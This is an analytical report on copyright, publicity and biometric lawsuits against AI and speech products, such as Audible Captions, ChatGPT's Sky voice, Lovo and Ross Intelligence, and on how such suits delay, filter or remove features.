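# Rights-holder lawsuits and the spread of generative AI capabilities

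## What rights holders can demand and how a delay is measured

Generative AI systems produce text, images, speech, music or video on request. Developers build them by training models on enormous collections of existing work, much of which belongs to someone else. Authors, newspapers, record companies, film studios and performers have sued AI companies, threatened to sue them and sold them licences, especially since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, by the journalist Chris Dorrell, put the number of US copyright cases at over 50. *AI Copyright Litigation v. Licensing*, by Argyle, Bradley and colleagues, compared trackers for December 2024 and found totals from 13 to more than 30. The totals differ partly because courts keep merging cases and partly because some trackers list only the notable ones.

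Over the same period, AI companies have released some features late, weakened others and withdrawn a few, sometimes soon after a lawsuit or a lawyer's letter. The order of events rarely shows how much the legal threat contributed, because companies also hold features back when they cost too much to run, safety staff object, or few people want them.

If private lawsuits can hold back a song generator, they might also restrain dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could contribute to mass harm, such as help with biological weapons. That seems less likely if users get the same song generator from another supplier. Judging whether lawsuits work first requires knowing what rights holders can demand. A rights holder here is a person or company that owns a copyright or controls the use of a voice, name or likeness.

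### Training claims and output claims

In a training claim, the rights holder argues that copying works to train the model was unlawful, whatever the model produces. In an output claim, the rights holder argues that something the model generated copies a protected work, voice or likeness. If a developer downloads all of a novelist's books for training, she has a training claim even if the chatbot never writes a line that resembles hers. If the chatbot also prints three pages of her latest novel on request, she has an output claim too.

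Atkinson and Morrison (2024) write in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* that direct infringement could occur when a developer collects data, trains on it or releases the model, and again when the model answers a prompt. Liability for direct infringement is strict, so the rights holder need not show that the developer knew about the infringement or intended it. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, trace eight stages from raw works to finished output. They warn against judging any stage alone, because the way a developer assembled its dataset can affect whether an output is lawful.

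Still, the simple split between output claims and training claims is mostly enough for studying delays. A company can meet an output claim with an output filter, software that blocks requests or results likely to infringe and leaves the model unchanged. A filter cannot resolve a training claim, because the copying has already happened. The company has to win in court, buy a licence, pay damages or train a new model on other data. We would therefore expect output claims to change features quickly, and training claims to lead to payments first and product changes later, if at all. Memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce parts of its training data closely, complicates this because a near-verbatim output supports both claims.

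Copyright mostly does not cover voices and faces, so US performers rely on the right of publicity, a body of state law that protects a person's name, voice and likeness against commercial use without consent. Its scope varies by state, and some states do not recognise it. Courts have often read the right broadly. Lee and colleagues cite Bette Midler, who successfully sued over a commercial that used a sound-alike singer. There is no general fair use defence, although some courts excuse a use that transforms the likeness into something new. A company that only sells a voice tool can also argue that its customers chose whom to imitate.

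### Fair use and the European exception

Fair use is the US defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new.
2. The nature of the original work. Fiction gets more protection than fact.
3. How much of the work the copier took.
4. The effect on the market for the original.

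None of these decides the matter alone, and judges weigh them case by case. In June 2025, two federal judges in California mostly sided with the AI companies on training with books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but they disagreed about market harm. Judge William Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing works, and he ruled for Meta only because the authors had brought weak evidence of market harm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* rightly stresses that both rulings are narrow.

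The Third Circuit, an appeals court, ruled the other way in September 2026 in a dispute over a legal research tool. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was "an ordinary copyright case" and that the copying was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect an early test of how far the reasoning extends. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the training question as unsettled on 5 November.

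So a company planning a release today has to guess whether a judge, possibly years from now, will find its training lawful. That uncertainty is a large part of what one might call legal friction, meaning the lawsuits, threats and unsettled licensing that make releasing a feature costlier or riskier.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions that let people with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to find patterns, trends and the like. Article 3 allows research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums to do this for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone to do it for any purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right, which for online material usually means a machine-readable notice. Article 4 is therefore an opt-out system. Many rights holders would prefer an opt-in system, under which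 a developer may use a work only if the owner agrees.

Lawyers dispute how far Article 4 covers the training of generative models, and it does not protect an output that reproduces a song or a chapter. Still, the outcome of a European training dispute can depend on a fairly concrete point, such as whether the owner posted a valid notice, while an American one depends on how a judge weighs four factors.

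### From the first letter to a licence

The cheapest step is the cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, which a rights holder sends before a lawsuit or instead of one. The letter has no legal force of its own, and the recipient may ignore it, but doing so can lead to higher damages if the rights holder sues. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), a court may reduce damages for an infringer who had no reason to suspect infringement and increase them for one who infringed wilfully. A company that carries on after receiving a detailed letter will struggle to claim that it had no reason to suspect this. Letters stay private unless someone publishes them, so the public record over-represents threats that one side chose to announce.

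The rights holder can then sue and ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* (2010) allows courts to grant temporary and final injunctions. An injunction binds the defendant throughout the United States, and a defendant who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt.

Winning the case does not bring a final injunction automatically. The Supreme Court explained why in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), an opinion that WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, publishes in its collection of judgments. MercExchange held a patent on a method of online selling, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license the patent and did not use it commercially itself. The appeals court reversed, under a general rule that an infringer should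 face an injunction in all but exceptional cases. The Supreme Court rejected both shortcuts. A plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction must show four things:

1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money and other ordinary legal remedies cannot adequately compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order.
4. A permanent injunction would not harm the public interest.

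*eBay* was a patent case, but the justices noted that they had long refused automatic injunctions in copyright cases too. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote separately that some firms use the threat of an injunction as a "bargaining tool" to charge exorbitant fees, and that damages may suffice when the patent covers only a small component of a product. A model trained on millions of works seems similar, since each work contributes so little, and this gives a judge some reason to prefer payment over an injunction.

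Lee and colleagues think that irreparable injury and inadequate damages are the same requirement, and that AI plaintiffs will often meet it because their losses are so hard to calculate. The parties then argue mostly about hardship and the public interest. If people mainly use a model for lawful purposes, including their own speech, a total ban is hard to justify. A judge can instead forbid only the infringing outputs and leave the company to build a filter, but filters miss some copying. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offered a filter that compared about 150 characters of its suggestions with public code, and as Lee and colleagues point out, a match of 149 characters would have passed. Courts in other countries follow their own rules, as in the German order against the music generator Suno.

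The timing of a feature's removal helps show why the company removed it. A final injunction requires a finding of infringement, which can take years. If a feature disappears a week after the complaint, the company either obeyed a preliminary order, which a judge can grant early to a plaintiff who seems likely to win, or decided on its own that keeping the feature was not worth a legal fight.

Then there is money. Statutory damages are sums per work that a US court may award without proof of actual loss. The rights holder can choose them, at any time before final judgment, instead of its actual losses and the infringer's profits. The total in dollars is

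$$D = N \times s, \qquad 750 \le s \le 30{,}000$$

where *N* is the number of works that the defendant infringed and *s* is the sum that the court considers just for each. If the owner proves wilful infringement, the ceiling on *s* rises to $150,000. If the infringer proves innocence, the floor drops to $200.

Because *N* counts works and not copies, a million users who each generate the same chorus do not increase the damages. But a developer that copied 100,000 eligible books faces at least $75 million, up to $3 billion in an ordinary case, and up to $15 billion if a court finds the copying wilful. Two rules reduce *N*. All the parts of a compilation count as one work. The U.S. Code's *Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement* also generally bars statutory damages for infringement that began before registration, with exceptions such as for owners who register soon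 after publication. Even so, the sums in a training case can threaten a company's survival. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with book authors.

The same arithmetic makes many output claims small. Fifty characters from fifty separate films, at the maximum for wilful infringement, come to $7.5 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. If such a company still changes its product overnight, it is probably also influenced by the prospect of an injunction, a wider training claim behind the output claim, or hopes of a deal with the studios. Lee and colleagues mention one way round the limit. Federal law also forbids removing or falsifying the credits attached to a work, with damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so in theory a plaintiff could count every output that bears a mangled watermark.

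A court can go further and order the destruction of infringing copies, along with the "plates, molds, matrices" and other articles that can reproduce them. Lee and colleagues argue that a model might count as such an article. They call deletion an exceptionally harsh remedy because it throws away all the computation that went into training. Deletion also affects delays differently from an injunction, because a company under an injunction can store the model and bring it back once the law changes or the owners agree to terms, but it cannot bring back a deleted model.

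A settlement that includes a licence gives both sides something. Dorrell reports that many firms have preferred licensing deals to a long wait for judgment. Argyle and colleagues describe how OpenAI pursued agreements with news publishers while others were suing it, reportedly at upwards of $10 million a year for the most prominent. A licence can also change the product, because the rights holder may insist on conditions about what users can make and where they can take it. Some defendants have less room to bargain because the losing side may have to pay the winner's lawyers. Lee and colleagues expect this risk to affect small and cautious defendants most, while well-funded AI companies can afford it.

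### What happens to the feature

A company under pressure from rights holders can respond in one of five ways. It can delay a feature, so that users get it later than they otherwise would have. It can remove a feature that users already have. It can filter a feature so that it refuses certain names, characters or songs. It can move the feature into a walled garden, a service whose creations users cannot download or use elsewhere. Or it can leave the feature unchanged and fight, pay or wait.

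These outcomes can follow one another. A company might remove a feature in March and restore it in June behind a filter, so a description of the outcome needs a date. Unchanged features are the easiest to overlook because people rarely report that a chatbot still works as before. Anyone who counts only withdrawals will overestimate how often legal threats succeed.

### Deployment lag

Deployment lag is the time between a capability being ready, or on offer in one market, and its being on offer in another market or to the public. As a formula it could hardly be simpler:

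$$L = t_{\text{offered}} - t_{\text{start}}$$

The hard part of measuring a delay is choosing its start and end dates. In an invented example, a company announces that a music feature will launch on 1 March, but releases it in the United States on 1 April and in Europe on 1 October. In mid-November it receives a legal threat and withdraws the feature everywhere, and in mid-May it brings the feature back under a licence. The lag is one month from the planned date to the American release, six months from the American release to the European one, and seven months from the planned date to the European release. The withdrawal adds a separate six-month gap, which is the only one with an obvious connection to the threat.

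Measuring a delay from a planned release date tends to exaggerate it, because companies announce hopeful schedules and then miss them for ordinary engineering reasons. The first release abroad is a firmer starting point, since the product worked by then, but a gap between countries also reflects privacy law, AI regulation, translation and local marketing. This comparison is impossible when a company holds a feature back everywhere. For a removed feature, the delay is best measured to the date it returns, though the company may restore a weaker version under the same name. If the feature has not returned, the delay is longer than the time that has passed so far. Filtering may remove the part of a feature that people wanted without delaying its release.

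The effect of the lawsuit is the time between the date users would have had the feature without the threat and the date they actually got it. None of these figures measures that effect. Nobody observes the first date, so it has to be inferred from evidence about what caused the delay.

### Separating the lawsuit from other causes

Timing is the usual starting point, but it is weak evidence alone. A change made two days after a lawyer's letter suggests that the letter prompted it, but companies often bundle changes, and a feature with falling usage may already have been due for removal. Usage figures from before the threat would help a great deal, but companies seldom publish them.

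A better sign is a close match between what the rights holder demanded and what the company changed. If a studio complains about its own characters and only those characters disappear, cost and low user interest are poor explanations, because neither would affect only one studio's property. A company short of computing power would more likely raise prices or cap use for everyone, and one worried about safety would restrict other risky material at the same time, whoever owned it.

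If a feature returns within weeks of the company signing a licence, that is even stronger evidence that the legal dispute was holding it up. If it remains unavailable after the lawsuit ends, something else was holding it back or the company lost interest in the meantime.

Internal documents and sworn testimony could often show whether a lawsuit caused a delay, but most disputes end before such material becomes public. Public statements are more common but less reliable. A failing company has reason to blame a lawsuit for its closure, a healthy one has reason to describe a forced retreat as voluntary caution, and rights holders like to claim credit.

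Finally, one can look at rivals that offered the same feature and received no legal threat. If they dropped it too, cost or demand becomes the likelier cause. But a rival may also drop the feature because it read about the lawsuit and expected a letter of its own. The lawsuit will deter some companies from ever building the feature, which leaves no letter or withdrawal from which to measure a delay.

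## Speech and voice features, from Kindle read-aloud to ChatGPT's Sky

Disputes over synthetic speech are older than generative AI. On 9 February 2009, Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, unveiled the Kindle 2, an e-book reader with a new text-to-speech function that let owners listen to an e-book without buying the audiobook.

### Kindle 2

The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, objected within three days, in an alert that Writer Beware's *Authors Guild Alert on "Text to Speech" Function of Kindle 2* (2009) reprints. The Guild called the voice only "serviceable" but expected it to improve rapidly. It worried about audiobooks, which had passed $1 billion in sales in 2007, while e-books sold a small fraction of that. It wanted Amazon to acquire audio rights before reading a book aloud, and it advised authors who still held their e-book rights not to sell them yet. It also suggested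 that publishers could forbid the audio function in their contracts and that Amazon could add a software tag to each forbidden title.

Amazon more or less adopted that remedy. *Kindle 2's TTS Flare-Up Quickly Extinguished* (Klie, 2009) reports that Amazon began shipping the device on 23 February and gave way on 27 February. That was 18 days after the announcement. Amazon (2009) maintained that the feature was legal because it made no copy, created no derivative work (a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation) and gave no performance. But it said it would let rights holders switch the feature off for individual titles. According to InternetNews' *Amazon Backtracks on Kindle Voice Feature*, the Guild praised the move and said it would take no further action. As a result, no judge considered Amazon's argument.

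Amazon's argument was probably a good one, since copyright covers public performances and a Kindle reading aloud to its owner at home is hardly public. Amazon likely gave way because it needed e-books to sell, and the Guild had just told authors to hold theirs back. It also had little to lose by conceding, since it owned two audiobook companies, Audible and Brilliance.

Random House began switching off Kindle's read-aloud feature on 12 May 2009. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to knowledge, at first counted more than 40 affected titles, including works by Toni Morrison and Stephen King. By 20 May the publisher had disabled the feature on all its Kindle e-books, according to the Reading Rights Coalition (2009), an alliance of disability groups. The coalition protested that the decision shut out 15 million Americans who could not easily read print. In 2010,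 US regulators granted an exemption that let users bypass the digital locks on a book if every e-book edition blocked reading aloud or screen readers, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures*.

Amazon dropped text-to-speech from its e-readers starting with the first Kindle Paperwhite in 2012. *Kindle's New Assistive Reader (Text-to-Speech) Video Demo* (Groezinger, 2025) describes its return to the devices in August 2025 as Assistive Reader, which the Kindle apps already offered. Hardware is a likelier cause of the removal than pressure from the Guild, since publishers could already disable text-to-speech on any title and had no obvious reason to demand that Amazon remove it altogether. Colorado College's *Quick Start Guide to Using Text to Speech on Kindles* (2026) tells students that they need Bluetooth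 headphones to hear anything on a new Paperwhite. It also tells them to check before buying a book that its publisher has left text-to-speech on, so the 2009 concession is still in effect after 17 years.

Some Kindle owners lost the ability to hear particular books on their Kindles, but synthetic speech did not become scarcer. Readers who commented on the Guild's alert pointed out that Microsoft's and Adobe's reading programs could already speak text aloud, and that the Guild had never objected to those.

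### Audible Captions

Ten years later, on 15 July 2019, Audible announced Captions, a feature that would transcribe an audiobook by machine and show listeners a few lines at a time as the narrator spoke. Several publishers sent cease-and-desist letters. Audible refused to stop, and seven publishers, including the five largest in the United States, sued it in New York on 23 August.

The publishers' lawyers, Cendali, Simmons and Romanoff (2019), based *Chronicle Books, LLC v. Audible, Inc* on the fact that a copyright owner holds several rights and can sell them separately. Audible had bought the right to distribute recordings, but the lawyers argued that turning a recording into text made an unlicensed copy and derivative work, and that sending the text to customers' phones infringed the distribution and display rights. They also complained about errors, which Audible had admitted might affect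 up to 6% of the text. In one example, the software transcribed "mazel tov" as "mazel tough".

Amazon's 2009 defence would not have helped here, since Captions put the words of the book on a screen. Audible relied on fair use. In a statement reprinted in Locus' *Audible's Caption Controversy* (2019), it argued that the scrolling lines could not substitute for a book, because listeners could not flip pages or read at their own pace, and that the feature would help children who struggled to read. The weak point was the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Amazon already sold Immersion Reading, which highlighted the text of a Kindle book while the audiobook played. Customers had to buy both editions to use it, and publishers and authors earned money from both. Captions would have given something similar to listeners who bought only the audiobook.

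The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction before 10 September, when they expected Captions to launch. An interim order soon barred Audible from releasing text from their books until Judge Valerie Caproni decided the request. At a hearing on 27 September, she appeared highly sceptical of the fair use defence. The parties settled in January 2020, and on 6 March, 196 days after the complaint, Caproni signed a final injunction that both sides had agreed to.

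The terms became public only because Caproni twice refused to let the parties keep them secret. Publishers Weekly's *Settlement Terms Revealed Mostly in Audible Captions Litigation* reports that Audible paid undisclosed sums to each of the seven publishers and to their trade body, the Association of American Publishers. The injunction forbids Audible to generate text from the seven publishers' audiobooks without express permission, and the settlement extends this requirement to the association's other members in good standing. Publishers Weekly's *In Final Settlement, Audible Agrees to Limit Its Captions Program* reports that Audible also told reporters, without binding itself, that it would seek permission for every book still in copyright. Audible kept Captions only as a small pilot for high school students, using public domain works.

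Of the voice and speech cases, the Audible case is the clearest example of a lawsuit causing a restriction. Audible insisted on its plan until a court intervened, and the final restriction covered the works the publishers had complained about but not public domain works. Transcription errors are another possible explanation, but Audible had known about them and had planned to go ahead anyway, leaving out the worst-affected titles.

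The length of the delay is harder to measure. Audible brought synchronised text to its own app on 18 February 2026, about six years and five months after the expected launch of Captions (Hershberger, 2026, *New Audible Feature Synchronizes Text and Audio*). But the new feature is Immersion Reading moved from Kindle to Audible, and it still requires customers to own both the ebook and the audiobook. Listeners could use this paid version on Kindle before, during and after the lawsuit. The free version has not arrived, so its delay has not ended. The lawsuit did not make machine transcription harder to get, because the order bound only one company and covered only its use of audiobooks.

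### The Sky voice

Speech features in chatbots involved a different kind of rights holder. On 25 September 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices, named Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. Two weeks earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the actor Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an AI assistant in the film *Her*, to provide a sixth. She declined. On 10 May 2024 Altman asked her team again, and three days later OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a much more natural spoken conversation.

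Johansson and others thought that Sky sounded like her. In the *Statement from Scarlett Johansson on OpenAI's use of the "Sky" voice*, she wrote that she had hired lawyers, who asked OpenAI to explain exactly how it had created the voice. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company's talks with her team began on 15 May and it withdrew Sky on 19 May. The voice had been available for almost eight months, and Johansson never had to file a lawsuit to have it removed.

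OpenAI said it paused Sky "out of respect" for Johansson's concerns, and denied any imitation. Its factual defense was fairly good. It had put out a casting call in May 2023 and recorded the actors in June and July, before Altman first approached Johansson in September, and it said a different actress had used her own natural voice. These dates all come from OpenAI, though, and Johansson's lawyers could have pointed to Altman's two offers. A jury might have wondered why the company wanted her so much if it did not want that sound. Bette Midler's old case over a sound-alike singer would have been the obvious precedent.

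Whatever its merits, Johansson's complaint almost certainly caused OpenAI to withdraw Sky. OpenAI removed only the voice she objected to and kept the other four, which used the same technology and cost the same to run.

The complaint probably did not delay the new voice mode. On 13 May OpenAI promised to start testing it with paying users within weeks, but a small group got it in July and most subscribers only from 24 September, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls out its Advanced Voice feature to ChatGPT Plus*. Outside testers were still looking for safety problems in late June, which explains some of the delay. The September release added five voices and left out Sky, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice is now rolling out for Plus and Team users*. ChatGPT went from five voices to four when OpenAI withdrew Sky, and to nine 128 days later.

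### Singing and voice cloning

OpenAI restricted the new voice mode in two other ways, and its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, gives a separate reason for each. The restrictions are easy to confuse because both limit the sounds users can get from the model.

The GPT-4o system card lists the restriction on singing under copyrighted content. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material, including audio, and adapted some of its text filters to work on spoken conversations. It also built filters to detect and block output containing music. For the limited test version of the voice mode, it also instructed the model not to sing at all.

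A total ban on singing seems excessive, since it also rules out centuries-old lullabies and songs the model makes up. But a filter that checks transcripts can recognise lyrics and can't recognise tunes, so forbidding all singing is much simpler than working out whether a hummed melody belongs to somebody. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *8th August 2024*, regretfully took the rule to be a way of avoiding copies of songs in the training data.

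Here OpenAI acted in anticipation of legal trouble. Its heading makes that motive fairly clear, but the system card mentions no letter or lawsuit that prompted the rule, so there is no start date to count from. OpenAI tied the instruction to the test version, which suggests it meant the ban to be temporary.

The other restriction stopped users from choosing whose voice the model spoke in. GPT-4o can generate speech in a person's voice from a short audio sample, and in rare cases during testing it imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI limited it to preset voices recorded by paid actors. A second program checks the output as the model produces it and ends the conversation if the voice does not match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, but it also wrongly ended some conversations, particularly in languages other than English.

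OpenAI's stated reasons for this were fraud by impersonation and the spread of false information. It described the risks as very similar to those of Voice Engine, its earlier system for generating speech in a given voice, which it had previewed in March 2024 but held back from general release. Voice Engine clearly worked, since OpenAI used it to turn written test questions into speech for GPT-4o in a range of voices and accents. The deployment lag was therefore real, but it had little to do with rights holders.

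Two facts support OpenAI's stated reason for banning voice cloning. First, the ban covered every voice, including the user's own and those of people who would never sue, whereas a company mainly worried about lawsuits from celebrities could have blocked only their voices. Second, competitors facing the same laws sold cloning anyway. Lovo, a Californian start-up, advertised how closely its clones resembled the original speakers. Google sells two voice-cloning products, Custom Voice and Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice, as Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) notes. Legal risk may still have played some part in OpenAI's decision, since offering only preset voices prevents most complaints from performers as well as most fraud. But a licence from a grandson would not remove the company's concern that a scammer could clone his voice to ask for money.

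### Why the law protects a person and not a sound

A lawsuit against Lovo shows why performers rely so little on copyright. In 2019 and 2020, people working for Lovo hired two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, through the freelance site Fiverr without identifying themselves. The actors later discovered that Lovo was selling clones of their voices, and they sued in 2024. On 10 July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but allowed their claims for breach of contract and under New York's publicity and consumer protection laws to continue, as Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) summarises.

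Copyright protects works fixed in some form, such as a particular recording. It does not protect the qualities of the recorded voice, a point that Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) draws from the ruling. US law even allows people to imitate a sound recording if they make the sounds afresh instead of copying the original. A voice clone does roughly that and produces sentences the actor never spoke, so there is usually no recording of the actor for it to infringe.

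Having a synthetic voice say new sentences is no defence to a publicity claim, because the claim depends on the speaker's identity. Consumer protection law deals with deception, such as passing off a synthetic voice as something it is not. Contract law can matter just as much. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, reads the case partly as a warning to companies that fail to contract properly with people they do not employ.

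A claim under these laws belongs to one person and concerns one voice, so a company can satisfy it by removing that voice and hiring somebody else on better terms. A single voice is easy to replace. OpenAI's casting call drew more than 400 submissions in under a week, and the company launched five voices about five months after the call. It promised the actors above-market pay for as long as it used their voices. A user who wants an article read aloud or a question answered will be happy with many different voices. The claim matters more when the customer wants a particular famous person's voice, but that is a small part of the market for synthetic speech.

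### What the voice actors' suits changed

Oetken's ruling decided which claims could proceed and did not order Lovo to remove anything. The case had not got much further by 28 May 2026, almost a year later, when Oetken paused it because Lovo had filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells off a company's assets. Lovo's petition listed $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026).

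A company that owes so little does not normally need to go bankrupt, so the cost of fighting the actors, or the fear of losing to them, plausibly pushed Lovo into bankruptcy. It may also have run out of customers. Lovo competed with much larger suppliers, and its figures don't show how its sales had been going.

One of those suppliers, ElevenLabs, survived a similar suit. Two audiobook narrators sued it in Delaware on 29 August 2024, alleging that it had cloned their voices and offered the clones to customers as "Bella" and "Adam", according to Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024). The parties settled after mediation, and the case closed in November 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Vacker v. Eleven Labs* calls it the first settlement among the 48 copyright lawsuits filed against AI companies by then. The same blog reported, while the suit was pending, that *The Atlantic*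 was using ElevenLabs voices to narrate some of its articles, so the suit evidently did not deter at least one customer with its own lawyers.

So far, neither suit has made synthetic speech scarce. Lovo's customers could move to ElevenLabs or Google, and anyone with some technical skill can download an open-weight model that clones voices.

Google now faces a dispute that resembles Johansson's. David Greene, a former host on the US network NPR, sued it on 23 January 2026 over NotebookLM, a research tool that turns a user's documents into a podcast with synthetic hosts. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), he alleges that Google copied recordings of him to develop the product, and that its male host speaks in his voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky within days, but Google is contesting the suit, which it calls "baseless", according to Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026).

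The defendant first moved the case to federal court, arguing that federal copyright law overrides state claims that are in substance copyright claims. Copyright does not protect the sound of a voice, so Greene would have had very little left if he could sue only under copyright law. On 23 July Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to the California courts. Greene's lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner explain in *BSF Team Secures Early Victory for David Greene in AI Voice Lawsuit* that the judge saw the claims as resting on Greene's personal attributes. The first six months of litigation settled which court would hear the case, but not whether the AI host sounds like Greene.

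Even if Greene wins, Google could presumably keep its podcast feature by changing the host's voice. A group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators in Chicago has brought claims that would be harder for Google to resolve. In May 2026 they filed nine class actions against companies including Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and ElevenLabs under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting biometric data such as voiceprints, measurements that can identify a speaker. The plaintiffs argue that the companies extracted voiceprints from recordings to train their speech models. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists Google's live voice assistant, YouTube's automatic dubbing and NotebookLM's podcasts among the products at issue.

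This is effectively a training claim, so replacing one voice with another would not resolve it. A company that lost might have to retrain its speech models without the disputed recordings, which would affect every voice it offers. But past cases under the same law suggest that it would pay a settlement instead. Google settled claims over face grouping in Google Photos for about $100 million, and a later case over voice and face models of Illinois schoolchildren for $8.75 million.

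## Ross Intelligence, a legal search product closed during its lawsuit

Before Lovo, another AI company, Ross Intelligence, had also closed with a lawsuit pending. The start-up, which sold a search engine for lawyers, switched off its product on 31 January 2021, less than nine months after Thomson Reuters sued it. No court had yet ruled on whether Ross had broken the law. The courts sided with Thomson Reuters years later.

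### The refused licence

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto had the idea for Ross during a contest to find uses for IBM's Watson system. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain English instead of using keywords. Their software searched about ten million court opinions and returned the passages that seemed to answer the question. The text of those opinions is in the public domain in the United States.

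Ross's software needed thousands of examples to learn which passages answered which questions. Thomson Reuters had something close to that in the headnotes on Westlaw, its legal research service. Westlaw's editors write these short summaries, each of which states one point of law from an opinion and links to the passage it comes from. Ross asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, as Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the trial court's main ruling.

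Ross then bought its examples from LegalEase Solutions. Lawyers working for LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase gave them a guide to turning headnotes into questions, with a warning not to copy and paste. According to Montgomery-Reeves, the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. So the software largely learned to make the same matches as Westlaw's editors, although its users never saw a headnote.

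Ross's staff also tried to get into Westlaw themselves. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a footnote in which the appeals court listed the attempts. Ross tried to use the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo practitioner to ask about an account, and another used a student account. Ross also ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched to Ross.

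Thomson Reuters sued Ross in Delaware in May 2020, according to the ABA Journal's *ROSS Intelligence will shut down amid lawsuit from Thomson Reuters*. The suit alleged copyright infringement and interference with contracts. The copyright claim concerned only training, since Ross's answers consisted entirely of public court opinions.

### Why Ross closed

ROSS Intelligence's founders explained the closure to customers in *Announcement* (2020), dated 11 December, about seven months after the complaint. They called the suit "spurious" and said it had stopped them from raising another round of funding, so the company was running out of money. They had stopped accepting new customers that Monday, and existing customers had until the end of January to export their data and move elsewhere.

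They also said that litigation was expensive, but that Ross had insurance for those costs and would fight on in court after the product was gone. This suggests that legal bills alone did not close Ross. Losing investment while the outcome was uncertain probably hurt the company more. The suit also crippled Ross's ability to explore a sale, according to LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down Under Pressure* (2020).

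Investors had good reason to avoid Ross in 2020, because their money might go to Thomson Reuters as damages several years later, and nobody knew how much Ross might owe. If Westlaw's headnotes count together as one compilation, statutory damages could not exceed $150,000. If each headnote counts separately, damages for the 2,243 that Bibas eventually found Ross had infringed would be at least $1.7 million, and up to about $336 million if the copying was wilful. Bibas left Thomson Reuters free to argue either version at trial.

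A larger company can withstand that uncertainty. Audible had Amazon's backing when it fought the publishers, and it lost only one feature when it gave in. Ross had a single product and needed outside money to keep it running. Even a much weaker claim could have closed Ross if the case had lasted longer than the company's savings.

Ross filed a counterclaim within days of the announcement, the Canadian technology site BetaKit reported. Ross accused Thomson Reuters of forcing it out of the market and using anticompetitive tactics to protect its dominance in legal research, according to *The San Francisco start-up accuses the media giant of anticompetitive practices* by Crowell & Moring, which represented Ross. Bibas later rejected the counterclaim, finding that Ross had not shown that Thomson Reuters misused its copyrights to stifle competition.

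### The 2025 ruling

Bibas, a Third Circuit judge, was handling the case as a visiting trial judge. In 2023, three years after the complaint, he left most of the dispute, including fair use, for a jury, so Ross still had a chance of winning. While preparing for an August 2024 trial, he studied the material again, postponed the trial and decided he had been wrong. He issued a new ruling on 11 February 2025, just over four years after Ross switched off its product.

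The judge first had to decide whether a headnote can be copyrighted, since it often stays close to the words of a public opinion. He compared the editor to a sculptor, who can copyright a statue but not the marble it is carved from. He found that choosing which words to keep is creative enough for copyright, which requires very little creativity.

Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes. Bibas then looked for copying in 2,830 of them, whose wording Ross's own expert had found to be close to the memo questions. He compared each question with the headnote and the original opinion. For 2,243 headnotes, the question was so much closer to the headnote than to the opinion that he thought no reasonable jury could deny the copying. He left the other headnotes for trial, along with the issue of whether some of the copyrights had expired.

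Ross's main defence was fair use. Bibas sided with Ross on two of the four factors, because the headnotes were not very creative and Ross had never shown them to the public. But he gave more weight to the other two, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, and Thomson Reuters won both.

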